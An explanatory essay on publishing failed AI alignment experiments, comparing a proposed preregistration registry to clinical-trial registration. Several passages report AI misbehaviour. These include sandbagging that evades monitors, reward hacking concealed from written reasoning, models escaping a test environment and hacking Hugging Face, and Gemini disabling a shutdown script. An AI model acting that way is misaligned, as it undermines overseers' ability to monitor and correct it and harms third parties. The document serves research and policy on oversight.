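# Publishing failed AI alignment work so that developers can slow down together

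## What counts as a negative alignment result, and how it could slow a race

Companies that build advanced AI systems also run experiments on how to keep those systems safe, and some of the experiments fail. Publishing the failures is good scientific practice. If it also showed every leading company that the methods for controlling AI were falling short, they might agree to slow down together. Nobody has yet put the whole arrangement into practice, but most of its parts exist in medicine, aviation or the AI industry.

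The process starts with results like this small one from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside AI models, could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components from a large set. Researchers hope that each component matches a concept a person could name. The team compared the tool with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that learns from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector built on a single autoencoder component could not fit even the training examples. A detector built on about twenty components could fit them, but did distinctly worse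 than the probe on the new disguises. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team did not think the findings would make a good paper, so they posted them as informal notes and said that they were giving this line of research a lower priority. If they had moved on quietly, researchers elsewhere might have kept investing in the tool. The findings were fairly easy to disclose because they concerned a research tool. A company that discovered its main safeguard was failing would find disclosure harder, because its customers and regulators would read the news too.

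### Alignment and the race

Alignment means getting an AI system to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts it in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system pursues the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on sound principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. Generalisation is the hard part, because the system will meet situations that its training did not cover, and its developers cannot be sure that its good behaviour will carry over.

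A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies are racing each other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that a company that slows alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), enormous sums of money are at stake, and American companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China.

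Some reasons for keeping up concern safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in the largest models, so a cautious company far behind the frontier could not study them. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. A developer that races for such reasons ought to care a good deal about evidence that its safety methods do not work.

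### Four kinds of evidence

A negative alignment result is documented evidence that a method for making an AI system behave as intended, or for checking that it does, failed or fell short. The evidence must include a test that others can examine. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that senior people in the industry privately feared what they were building. His statement is not a negative result because it describes what people believe and includes no such test.

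The plainest kind of evidence is a method that failed when researchers tested it. Even here "failed" needs a yardstick. Researchers at Anthropic score alignment methods by how much of the distance to a perfect result they cover:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the method is applied, and the optimum is the highest possible score. If a model starts at 0.60 on a test whose maximum is 1, a method that raises its score to 0.70 has a closed fraction of 0.25. A method that leaves the score at 0.60 gets 0, and one that lowers it to 0.50 gets −0.25. The DeepMind case would not count as negative on this scale, because the autoencoders did carry useful information. They fell short because a method that needed fewer resources worked better.

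A monitoring tool can also become less reliable gradually, without failing any single test. The main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims or actions. Pachocki calls it OpenAI's primary bet for checking alignment, and says the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at controlling what they write, and they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra adds that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected by the monitors. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it tends to do.

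Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for spotting bad behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by gaming the grading, rose by 26 percent in the model's solutions. Mentions of it in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run.

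A failed alignment evaluation is evidence about one model. The developer puts the model in situations where it could overstep its instructions or permissions, and counts how often it does. Results from these evaluations have often been encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. An article from the American Enterprise Institute describes similar progress during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. Collecting only the failures would omit this progress and be as one-sided as collecting only the successes. However, a failure shows that a model can misbehave, while a clean record "does not establish reliability across settings", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

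The last kind is a safety incident, in which an AI system did, or nearly did, something harmful or unauthorised outside a planned test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. Incidents are messier than planned experiments, but they are hard to keep private when there is a victim. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

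All four differ from the finding that a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. A capability finding shows what a model can do, which can help sell it. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. The launch page for the same model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, among its achievements. A rival that reads either page learns that it may be behind, which is a reason to speed up. A failed safety method does little to help sell a model. Of the four results, declining monitorability is the closest to a capability finding, since one of its causes is that the models are getting smarter.

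*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for developers to halt work together, but the scheme focuses on dangerous capabilities and leaves alignment evaluations for later work.

### From a failed test to a slower race

For a negative alignment result to slow a race, six things have to happen in order.

1. Someone runs the test. Evaluations take time and developers want to release quickly, so Alaga and Schuett expect some to skip them. Sometimes the test does not exist yet. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning, and that nobody knew because the benchmark for it came later.

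2. Someone records the result. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes negative results as seldom published in AI. Journals tend to reject them, and the hours spent writing one up bring few citations.

3. The result reaches people who can act on it, chiefly the heads of rival companies and governments. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, collects accounts from current and former staff, and they conflict. One OpenAI researcher said that the company publishes most of its work on extreme risks; a former colleague described pushback against such work. The post's author suspects commercial motives in some cases but thinks that lack of time and similar dull reasons probably explain most of the silence. Incidents seem to travel better. Within weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition,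 Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, cited escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models in a call for mandatory rules.

4. Those people believe it. Independent replication is uncommon in AI, and researchers gain little by breaking other people's results, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Rivals also have grounds for suspicion. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 for the option of an industry-wide pause, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), drew attention to the timing. Coxon felt the need to add that his own warning was "not a marketing stunt".

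5. Slowing down becomes their best response. A company can accept every word of a rival's bad news and still press on, if it expects the others to press on as well.

6. They can see that the others have slowed. Otherwise each has only the others' word for it. Anthropic itself wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The companies want neutral, government-backed arrangements that can verify a slowdown, Nolan reports.

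Each step depends on the ones before it, so doing one well cannot make up for failing at another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all six succeed is then about 26%. Making one step certain, say with a perfect system for recording results, raises that to about 33%. If every company would keep going no matter what it learned, perfect records would not slow the race at all.

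Publishing a negative result can also make the world less safe. If the careful developers believe the result and slow down while a careless one carries on, the careless one takes the lead.

### Learning and slowing down

Researchers can publish a negative alignment result to save others from repeating an approach that does not work, to give all developers a shared reason to slow down, or both.

Learning needs only the first four steps, and only researchers have to believe the result. They can change course without anyone else's agreement. Researchers already learn this way on a modest scale. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reached a similar conclusion to the DeepMind team's, although two people worked on both projects, so the agreement is not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin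 and colleagues, 2026) started from the growing number of negative results. In an artificial test where the true features were known, the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. OpenAI has since opened a research blog for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published" (OpenAI, *Hello World*).

None of this required anyone to train a model more slowly, and a result that researchers can learn from may even speed up a rival. A company that reads the DeepMind notes can skip an expensive tool, use the cheap probe instead, and spend the savings on its next model.

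A single failure is also weak grounds for slowing down. Smith and colleagues warned that no individual negative result should change minds very much, and that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. If one method fails, the next may still work. The case for a slowdown would need many failures across different methods, or the failure of a method that developers had no replacement for. Chain-of-thought monitoring may be the closest example of such a method, though Pachocki still hopes to repair it.

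People in the AI industry have already raised the idea of slowing down. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if alignment proved close to unsolvable, its role would be to gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe and to "sound the alarm". It suggested that in a slightly less bleak case, the response could include halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

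These are mostly statements of intent, and the slowdown is still largely a proposal. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face incident, but that was one company reacting to its own accident. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown and does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were still calling on the frontier developers to set up a framework for pacing their work together (New York State Assembly, 2026).

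## Registering a safety experiment before it is run

Many failures can justify a slowdown only if somebody knows how many methods developers have tried. Five failures are alarming if developers tried five methods, but could be an ordinary year of research if they tried fifty. Outsiders rarely learn how many were tried, because companies choose which experiments to report. Medicine has had the same problem for decades and has partly solved it by requiring researchers to register a study before they know the results.

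### What readers of the journals missed

Publication bias is the tendency for successful results to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to count. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) identified unpublished trials using records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They state in advance how they will collect and analyse the data, and later submit the results. The team obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

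| FDA's verdict | Trials | Articles presenting the trial as positive | Articles presenting it as not positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, and 48 of them (94 percent) looked positive. The FDA saw 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51 percent) positive.

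Missing articles account for only about half of that gap. If the 51 articles had all matched the FDA's conclusions, 37 of them, or 73 percent, would have been positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 articles that reported a disappointing trial as a success. In each of those trials, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand as the main test. The articles emphasized another, favorable result, and nine of them left out the failed one altogether.

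The drugs still beat a placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's full set of trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had held the bad results back or editors had turned them down.

An AI developer could mislead its readers by leaving a failed safeguard out of its reports, or by running the safeguard through several tests and reporting only the one it passed.

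### How trial registration works

The FDA's files were meant for its own reviewers. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, grew out of a 1997 US law. According to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), an entry must give the study's purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria, recruitment status, and primary and secondary outcomes.

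At first many researchers did not register their trials. A series of scandals followed. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over trial results it had suppressed (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). The results showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thinking in children. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, began to reject new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The editors had no legal power to require registration, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals.

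Registering a trial does not by itself require anyone to report the results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added that requirement for many trials, with results due in the registry within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. Lawyers and companies disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a final rule settled the question in 2017 and let the FDA impose fines of more than $10,000 a day.

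DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, describe two features that an AI registry could copy. Each trial has one lead sponsor, the organisation responsible for the entry. A sponsor whose trial looks overdue only because its entry is out of date is still breaking the law, so it has a reason to keep the entry accurate.

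### Whether registration changed the results

Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

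The drop might have happened because researchers lost the freedom to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If researchers could have made that measure the primary one afterwards, about half of the trials might have looked like successes, which is close to the earlier rate. Unpublished trials cannot explain the drop, since nearly all large trials from this institute are published.

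Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with stronger treatments, because the share using a placebo was 60 percent before 2000 and 64 percent after. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Registration began at the same time as these changes, so the data cannot separate their effects. "Registered" here also means only that a trial was in the registry before its results came out. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so some researchers may have registered when the work was well under way.

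Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Before any results exist, reviewers assess the study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

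That difference is very large, and less bias is a plausible cause of much of it. However, the researchers chose their format. Someone who doubts a famous finding and wants to repeat the experiment has good reason to pick a format that guarantees publication, and such experiments may fail more often whatever the format.

The evidence that publication bias exists is stronger than the evidence that registration fixes it. Turner and colleagues compared two accounts of the same trials. The other two papers compared different groups of studies, which could differ for many reasons besides registration.

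### Who fills in the registry

DeVito and colleagues checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the final rule by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (41 percent) and 2,686 at all (64 percent). The team could find no fine that the FDA had ever imposed, though they estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31 percent of its own trials on time. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest.

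The FDA has become somewhat more active since. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36 percent missing in 2019, but the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not say what period its figure covered. Formal action is still rare. By late April the FDA had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold (2026) in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. European sponsors post 48 percent of results within the legal time limit,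 compared with 41 percent in the American data from 2019, and the European regulator is bringing in new enforcement measures, according to Pkhakadze (2026) in *Key Finding*.

People disagree about why results go missing. Marty Makary, who headed the FDA when the reminders went out, accused companies of suppressing bad results to protect their share price. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think that is true in a few cases. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was supposed to report the results, and sometimes the sponsor no longer exists.

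Without a law, reporting can be much worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90 percent of the universities' trials whose results were due had none in the American registry. US law covered only four of these 1,468 trials. However, some results missing from the registry are published in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found registry results for 46 percent and journal articles for 69 percent.

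Outsiders can at least see which sponsors are late to report trial results. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors and lists each overdue trial. The institute doesn't need the sponsors' cooperation, because the registry is public.

### Why AI safety work stays unpublished

Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with those that had been published. Nobody can do the same for alignment research because AI has no similar records. The evidence on unpublished safety work comes mostly from staff accounts in *On closed-door AI safety research*, which also lists possible motives for secrecy, though not all of them apply to failures.

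The time needed to write a paper discourages researchers from publishing failed experiments. A failed experiment can take as long to write up as a successful one, and researchers also have the company's next model to work on. Researchers at Anthropic told the post's author that they were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of producing it.

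Competition mainly discourages companies from publishing their successes. A technique that makes a model more reliable is worth money, and a company that keeps it secret can present itself as the safe choice or get ahead of future regulation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Makers of self-driving cars behave similarly. In interviews published by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025, people in that industry treated crash data as a competitive asset, and one called it "the new gold". A failed method is less valuable to a rival, although knowing about it saves the rival from trying it.

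Reputation is probably the bigger obstacle to publishing failures. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Former DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. The post suggests that a company might even hide a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

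Some secrecy is justified. A paper on how to bypass the safeguards of a model already in use could help criminals, and some safety research makes models more capable. Researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI could learn to misbehave.

These accounts are few, many of the speakers are anonymous, and the newest date from 2025. They are also mixed, since an Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt commercially. The accounts show that companies leave some work unpublished, but not how much or whether they withhold failures more often than successes, which a registry would show.

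No public registry of alignment experiments appears to be in operation. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, the researcher Aaron Scher proposed linking a registry to a journal that would promise to publish the results whatever they were. The closest to this is Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that planned to take its first submissions in 2026. It is starting with theory, and one of its organisers gave low priority to accepting experiments based on their design.

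### What an entry could contain

The table below adapts a clinical trial entry to a hypothetical alignment experiment. A developer wants to train a model to disclose its reward hacking. The model currently discloses 60 percent of its hacks.

| Field | What the developer enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One claim that the test could prove wrong | Training on honest self-reports makes the model admit more of its hacks |
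| Model class | Type and rough size, without a product name | Language model, at least a tenth the size of the company's largest |
| Effort planned | Staff time, computing power and number of versions to try | Two people for three months, 5 percent of the team's computing budget, up to ten versions |
| Success criterion | The measure, with a threshold for success and one for failure | On new tasks, 80 percent or more is a success and less than 68 percent a failure |
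| Date | Registration, planned end, and deadline for the result | 1 February, 30 April, 31 July |
| Holder | Who keeps the entry, and who must complete it | A university archive; the company's head of alignment |
| Embargo | What stays private, and until when | Everything except the date, the company and the deadline, until 31 January |

The success criterion matters most, because it stops the developer from choosing a measure afterwards that makes the result look better. The thresholds here correspond to closing half and one fifth of the gap between the model's present score and a perfect one. Anything between them counts as inconclusive. The FDA's reviewers also needed a middle category, for the 12 of 74 antidepressant trials they found neither positive nor clearly negative.

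The effort field helps readers interpret both failures and successes. A method that fails after two weeks' work may deserve another try, while one that fails after a year with a large budget is much worse news. Recording the number of versions tried also helps readers judge whether a success was luck. Suppose a method is useless, but each version has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by accident. If the team tries twenty versions and reports the best, the chance of a false success rises from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An AI company can often run twenty versions of an experiment in a week, while a drug company can seldom afford to run the same large trial twenty times, so the effort field matters more in AI than it would in medicine.

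The deadline for reporting results should run from the planned end date, even if the team gives up early. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting a failure by never declaring the experiment finished. The one-year deadline in the US law is also too long for a field where companies replace their models within months.

The entry names a person because of the confusion that Wicks and Clissold describe. An outside archive keeps the entry because a developer that kept its own entries could quietly change the success criterion after seeing the results.

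The embargo has a precedent in medicine. American trial sponsors can obtain a "certificate of delay", which postpones the reporting deadline for a limited time, usually because the product is not yet on sale. In 2019, DeVito and colleagues found 666 trials with such a certificate. This kind of embargo hides the contents of an entry but not its existence, so outsiders can count the experiments and notice when a result fails to appear, which they cannot do under the Google DeepMind embargo.

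### Would it work?

Much alignment research is exploratory, and researchers change their plans quickly as they see results. If they had to register every idea, they would either stop exploring or fill the registry with meaningless entries. US law deals with a similar difficulty by exempting the earliest trials in people and small feasibility studies of devices from registration. An AI registry could also borrow the FDA's older rule and cover only tests that a developer intends to cite as evidence that a model or a safeguard is safe. Many useful failures would then fall outside the registry, possibly including Google DeepMind's disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside models.

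A developer could also run experiments privately, then register only the successful ones as if they had not yet been run. This is much harder in medicine, where a trial leaves traces with hospitals, patients and ethics committees. An AI experiment may leave traces only on the developer's own computers, so an auditor would have to compare the registry with the developer's records of its experiments. Without such checks, a registry could make selective reporting look more respectable than it does now.

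Registration can also reveal a company's plans. Drug companies accept this, but they usually hold patents by the time they test a drug in people, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps some commercially sensitive details private. An AI developer has less protection if a rival copies its idea. An embargo and a vague description of the model class would help, but they would help less with information hazards, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. Scher points out that if researchers left dangerous topics out of an otherwise full registry, a newcomer could tell from the gaps where to look. He also thinks that registration should not oblige anyone to publish a dangerous result. An AI registry would therefore need a way to close an entry without revealing the findings. Someone other than the developer would have to approve this, because developers could otherwise hide embarrassing failures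 by calling them hazards.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody would comply. In medicine, registration worked best when the body requiring it controlled something researchers wanted. Companies need the FDA's approval to sell a drug, so the FDA could insist on seeing every trial in an application. The journal editors could offer publication. The duty to post results was backed only by fines, which the FDA did not impose, and more than a third of the results were missing. Journal editors would have little influence over AI developers, who can publish on their own websites. Regulators, large customers or outside evaluators might have more if they refused to count unregistered tests as evidence of safety.

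In the medical figures, large, experienced sponsors reported far more reliably than small ones. This is one encouraging sign, because frontier developers are large. There are also few of them, and a website that tracked half a dozen companies would be much easier to run than one that tracks thousands of trials.

Scher himself concluded that a registry did not seem a very good idea, given the effort it would take and its chances of success. He doubted that experienced researchers should spend their time reviewing entries, but without review the registry would be of little use, because an incompetent team's failure is weak evidence about the method. He preferred easier steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers. Those steps would help other scientists avoid dead ends, but a rival company still could not tell whether five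 reported failures came from five attempts or fifty.

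## Writing up an attempt that failed

Even if developers registered every safety experiment, readers would still have to work out what each failure meant. The method may be unable to do the job, the team may have used it badly (with too little data or the wrong settings), or it may fail only on the model and task the team chose. Other developers should worry if the method cannot work, but a badly run experiment mostly needs to be run again. Someone reading a one-line announcement could not tell which had happened.

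Results can depend heavily on which version of a method a team tests. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three designs of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, but a fourth recovered 43 percent. In an easier version of the test, the fourth design recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. A team that had tried only one of the weaker designs might have dismissed sparse autoencoders altogether.

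Sometimes the test is at fault. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a test in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to let the shutdown happen. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent failure of alignment was confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

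### How far one failure should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose a reader gives a method a 40 percent chance of being sound, meaning good enough for its job. A team then tests the method and it fails. The reader's new belief depends on how often a sound method would fail that test, and how often an unsound one would:

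P(sound | fail) = P(sound) × P(fail | sound) / [P(sound) × P(fail | sound) + P(unsound) × P(fail | unsound)]

If the test was thorough, a sound method might fail it only 20 percent of the time and an unsound one 90 percent. A failure would then lower the reader's belief that the method is sound from 40 percent to (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62, or about 13 percent. If the test was weak, so that a sound method would fail it 70 percent of the time and an unsound one still 90 percent, the belief would fall only to 0.28 / 0.82, or about 34 percent.

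With these numbers, six weak failures lower the reader's belief as far as one thorough failure does, but only if the six are independent. Teams that share software, data or a mistaken assumption may all fail for the same reason, and a reader then learns little more from six reports than from one.

The numbers are invented, and two honest readers could choose different ones. A developer whose engineers spent a year on the test might use 20 percent. A rival that has seen only a short announcement could reasonably assume 70 percent and carry on as before. A good write-up gives the rival enough detail to make its own estimate.

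The formula also doesn't specify what the method must be good enough to do. A reader's estimate could drop from 40 to 13 percent for detecting harmful requests but stay at 40 percent for another use of the same tool.

### What the report should contain

1. **The claim tested.** The team should name the job, the measure and the level of performance it expected, so that readers can see what the result contradicts.

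2. **The effort spent.** The team should state what it actually spent, in the same terms as a registry entry. The DeepMind team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and to drop it if there are no signs of life. That may be a sensible way to run a laboratory, but outsiders need to know when a method got only two weeks.

3. **Baselines.** A simpler rival method shows whether anything can do the task. A deliberately crippled version shows whether the method adds anything. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their autoencoders at random values, so that those parts could not learn. The frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts. High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful.

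4. **Positive controls.** A positive control is a case that should succeed if the test is working. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard benchmarks for autoencoders. The audit used artificial data with known features and included a perfect autoencoder, built directly from those features. If a benchmark gives the perfect autoencoder a poor score, the benchmark is at fault.

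5. **Model and scale.** Most experiments use small models, while a slowdown would concern the largest ones. The report should name the model and give any reason to think that the result carries over.

6. **Uncertainty.** Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder and changed only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level. On one benchmark the average score was 0.094 and the necessary difference was 0.083, so a single comparison was mostly noise. On a steadier benchmark, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

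7. **What would reverse the conclusion.** The team should describe a result that would make it take the method up again. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether it has given up on the method or only on this version.

### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

According to a progress update from Google DeepMind, the team's two main goals in 2024 both concerned sparse autoencoders. The team had invested heavily in them before it checked whether they were useful.

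Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders could ever help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be competitive with simpler tools at some task. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful requests. They expected a detector built on a few autoencoder components to handle requests disguised in unfamiliar ways better than a linear probe, because the detector would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

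They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to comply. The team used four kinds of jailbreak in training and kept two others for the final test. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

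The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The autoencoder detectors did worse than the probe, though the team had expected them to do better.

A further experiment suggested a reason. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the model's activity. It scored about 0.002 lower on familiar requests than a probe trained on the original activity, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these differences are on the same scale as the main score, using the rebuilt version raised the share of misranked pairs on unfamiliar requests from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered mainly for new disguises.

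The notes cover much of the list above. The claim is specific and the baseline is strong. The team also tried many versions: they retrained autoencoders from scratch on chat data, fine-tuned existing ones, reset some of the components, and varied how many components a detector could use. The ways of training on chat data all worked about equally well, so a poor choice among them probably doesn't explain the failure.

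The notes are weaker on the resources used and the size of the failure. They give neither staff time nor computing cost. The size of the failure is unclear because the summary describes detectors with several components as "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar requests, while the results section mentions only "a small gap".

The positive control is the biggest problem. The probe's near-perfect score proves that the task was possible, but not that a good autoencoder would have beaten the probe. In hindsight, the team said it was unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe at this task. One commenter thought the autoencoder started at a big disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activity. If that is right, a sound method could easily have failed, and the experiment was closer to the weak test in the example than to the thorough one.

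Smith and colleagues also listed possible causes. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, which could be a fundamental problem for the approach. Or the autoencoders might have missed or blurred some of the concepts, which better training could fix. The researchers guessed that several causes contributed.

They changed course partly because other groups were finding failures too. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, some with scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the lead researchers wrote that they had repeatedly believed promising results at first, only to see the improvements disappear once they found a strong baseline.

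The DeepMind team moved on to other work, including comparing models and studying ones that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In its December 2025 review, the team said it had made significant tactical errors in 2024. It had judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few components, and had learned much less from that than from practical tasks.

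Later replies have mostly narrowed the negative result without overturning it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the failures came from tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Autoencoders have done better at finding concepts that nobody specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. The DeepMind team similarly called autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery. Peng and colleagues add that positive results are starting to appear on tasks with known concepts.

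The researcher Sam Marks raised a different objection in the comments on the DeepMind notes. Linear probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for some important safety problems. For instance, it may be impossible to collect examples that distinguish a model saying what it believes from a model saying what it thinks people believe. Marks had used autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a classifier without labelled data on gender, but he conceded that a much simpler method had also worked well on that task. This made him less confident that his own method would succeed on harder ones.

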